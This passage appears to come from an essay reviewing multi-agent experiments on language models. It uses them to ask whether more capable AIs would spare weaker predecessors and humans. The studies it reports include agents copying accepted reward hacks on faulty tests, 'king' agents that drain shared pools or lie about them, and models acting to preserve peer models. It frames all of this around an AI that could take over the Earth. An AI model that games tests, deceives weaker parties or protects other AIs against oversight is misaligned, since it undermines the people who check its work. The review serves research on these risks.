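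An AI also can't count on its successors to share its disposition. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline at OpenAI did not hold for every model. Affonso attributes most of these differences to how each company trains its models. Developers chose that training for their own reasons, and an earlier model would have had no say in it.

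### Models as judges of other agents

Premise 4 also requires successors to treat a guilty predecessor worse than an innocent one. In April 2026, Wei and colleagues tested whether language models make this distinction. They described their three-player common-pool game to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked the models to label each player's action as good or bad. They ran each case 50 times and gave the two actions neutral names.

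Both models approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing, almost regardless of who else was in the group. This is close to image scoring, the norm that gives agents no credit for refusing to help cheats. Wei and colleagues then gave the models either a summary of what the leading eight norms have in common or a statement that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders. The models became more willing to approve of a refusal when both other players had bad reputations, but when only one did, they approved of it in only a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models tend to be "overly forgiving".

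If successors judged in this way, an AI could expect mercy no matter what it had done to humans. The same leniency might also protect humans, since other AIs would disapprove of an AI that destroyed them for what they had done to animals. But that disapproval would deter the AI only if later agents acted on it, and lenient agents might not.

Zhu and colleagues' agents were stricter in practice. When one agent always refused to help, the others heard of it and gradually stopped helping it. Those agents had resources to lose, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini had nothing at stake when they judged strangers. A model's stated verdict may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat a predecessor whose property it could take.

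### How an accepted violation spreads

The case for sparing humans depends partly on the fear of setting a precedent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) offers indirect evidence that precedents influence AI agents. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave more than 20,000 agents programming problems that contained a faulty test. No correct program could pass the test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy it. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test or report the fault.

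Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which broke the rule in only 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' work. When the file showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw this also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled "accepted", 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

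Punishing a cheater only partly reduced copying. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that had been accepted. When agents also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was labelled "accepted".

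In a chain of AIs, this seems to give each one more reason to fear that breaking the norm of protecting predecessors would set a precedent. But if an earlier AI has already broken the norm without consequences, later ones may take this as permission, and a record of the violation might spread the behaviour more than deter it.

Successors may also be harder to influence than teammates. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty file. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were much closer, at 39% and 32%. So a precedent may influence a successor less when the successor knows of it only from notes.

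Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also points out that a cheat shows other agents a method that works, so they may copy it because it solves their problem rather than because it seems allowed. Cheating on a test also has no victim comparable to a weaker agent, and an AI able to kill humans would have little need for an example to learn how.

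### When one agent has all the power

The participants in most of these experiments were equals, but in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent power over three others. Borah adapted an earlier experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. In Borah's version, four copies of the same model draw on a shared pool of 120 dollars for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to a limit of 120 dollars. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left.

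When all four agents had equal power, most of the models kept the pool going. In another version, three "peasants" chose first, and then a "king" could take everything that remained. Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 72.7% lower than among equals. When the king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool, the share was 87.3% lower. With a "boss", who chose last but could take no more than 30 dollars a round, it was 34.5% lower.

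Many kings acted against their own interest. If nobody took anything, each agent would earn 30 dollars a round, or 360 over the whole game. A king who seized a full pool in the first round would earn 40 dollars and end the game. Kings played by GPT-4o Mini took an average of 96% of what was left, and their pools lasted one round. In a separate test, the model correctly answered every question about how much an agent could take without running the pool down.

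Thompson expects a patient AI to tax weaker agents moderately, but Borah's results show that we can't assume a powerful agent will work out its long-term interest and act on it. They also show that powerful agents don't always plunder. With GPT-4o as king, the pool survived in all five runs. In the surviving runs that Borah examines most closely, with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share. A selfish agent would behave this way if it expected to gain from restraint until the end was certain.

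In the human experiment, too, giving one player this kind of power damaged cooperation. People played each game only once, so the kings had less reason to hold back. Of the language models, GPT-4o behaved most like the human kings, while smaller models took three to four times as much.

But Borah's kings never face a stronger king. Their power comes from the rules rather than from greater ability, and the peasants can still hurt them by draining the pool. The game therefore tests restraint towards weaker agents who can affect the king's income. Humans might not have that power over an AI.

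Other studies vary agents' ability but not their power. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave groups of ten identical agents a task in which helping took nothing from the helper, and found no clear relation between a model's general ability and how well its group did. Groups of o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, while groups of the more capable o3 reached 17%. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) mixed models in the same group. Cooperation steadily declined as reasoning models replaced copies of GPT-4o, partly because the remaining copies of GPT-4o also became less generous.

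Neither study shows how a strong agent treats one it could destroy. But together with Zhu and colleagues' results, they count against any simple rule that smarter models are kinder or crueller. Much depends on whether a model can gain from cooperating and whether it detects that opportunity.

The dictator game is closer to the situation of a permanently dependent recipient. One player divides a sum of money, and the other has to accept whatever it gets. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) proposes a way to test language models in this game under many prompts. Vallinder and Hughes mention an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 divided the money more fairly than people do. Models may therefore share with the powerless even when nobody will reward them, though giving up a few points in a game is much easier than giving up control of the Earth.

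*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study, found that models sometimes act to protect other models, and do so more when the other model has been cooperative. This behavior may reflect an attachment learned in training rather than any calculation about successors, and it may not extend to humans.

### The experiment that nobody has run

No published study appears to combine increasingly capable agents, a record that successors can see, and a recipient who can never reciprocate. The table shows how close the main experiments come to doing so.

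| Experiment | Rising capability | Record visible to successors | Recipient who can never repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offerman and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vallinder and Hughes | No | Yes, up to three rounds back | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | No | Yes, through gossip | No |
| Vaid | No | Yes, in some experiments | No recipient |
| Borah | No, one agent has more power under the rules | No successors | No, peasants can still drain the pool |
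| *Benevolent Dictators?* | No | No successors | Yes |

The Tilburg experiment lacks a growing gap in ability but has the other two features, because a player who has already chosen can only wait for the next player's decision. Affonso compared successive generations of real models, but no newer model had to decide what happened to an older one.

A closer test would order models from weakest to strongest and let each decide whether to take its predecessor's resources. The first model would have no choice to make, like the first player at Tilburg. Researchers could hide the record from some successors, tell others that they were the last, and vary how much a model gained by taking everything. They could also let the models protect one another while excluding the first, which would test premise 6 directly.

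Even then, models would risk losing only points, which they might not care about the way an AI would care about its own survival. The test would show whether models understand the argument and follow it in a game, but not whether an AI that could take the Earth would hold back because of it.
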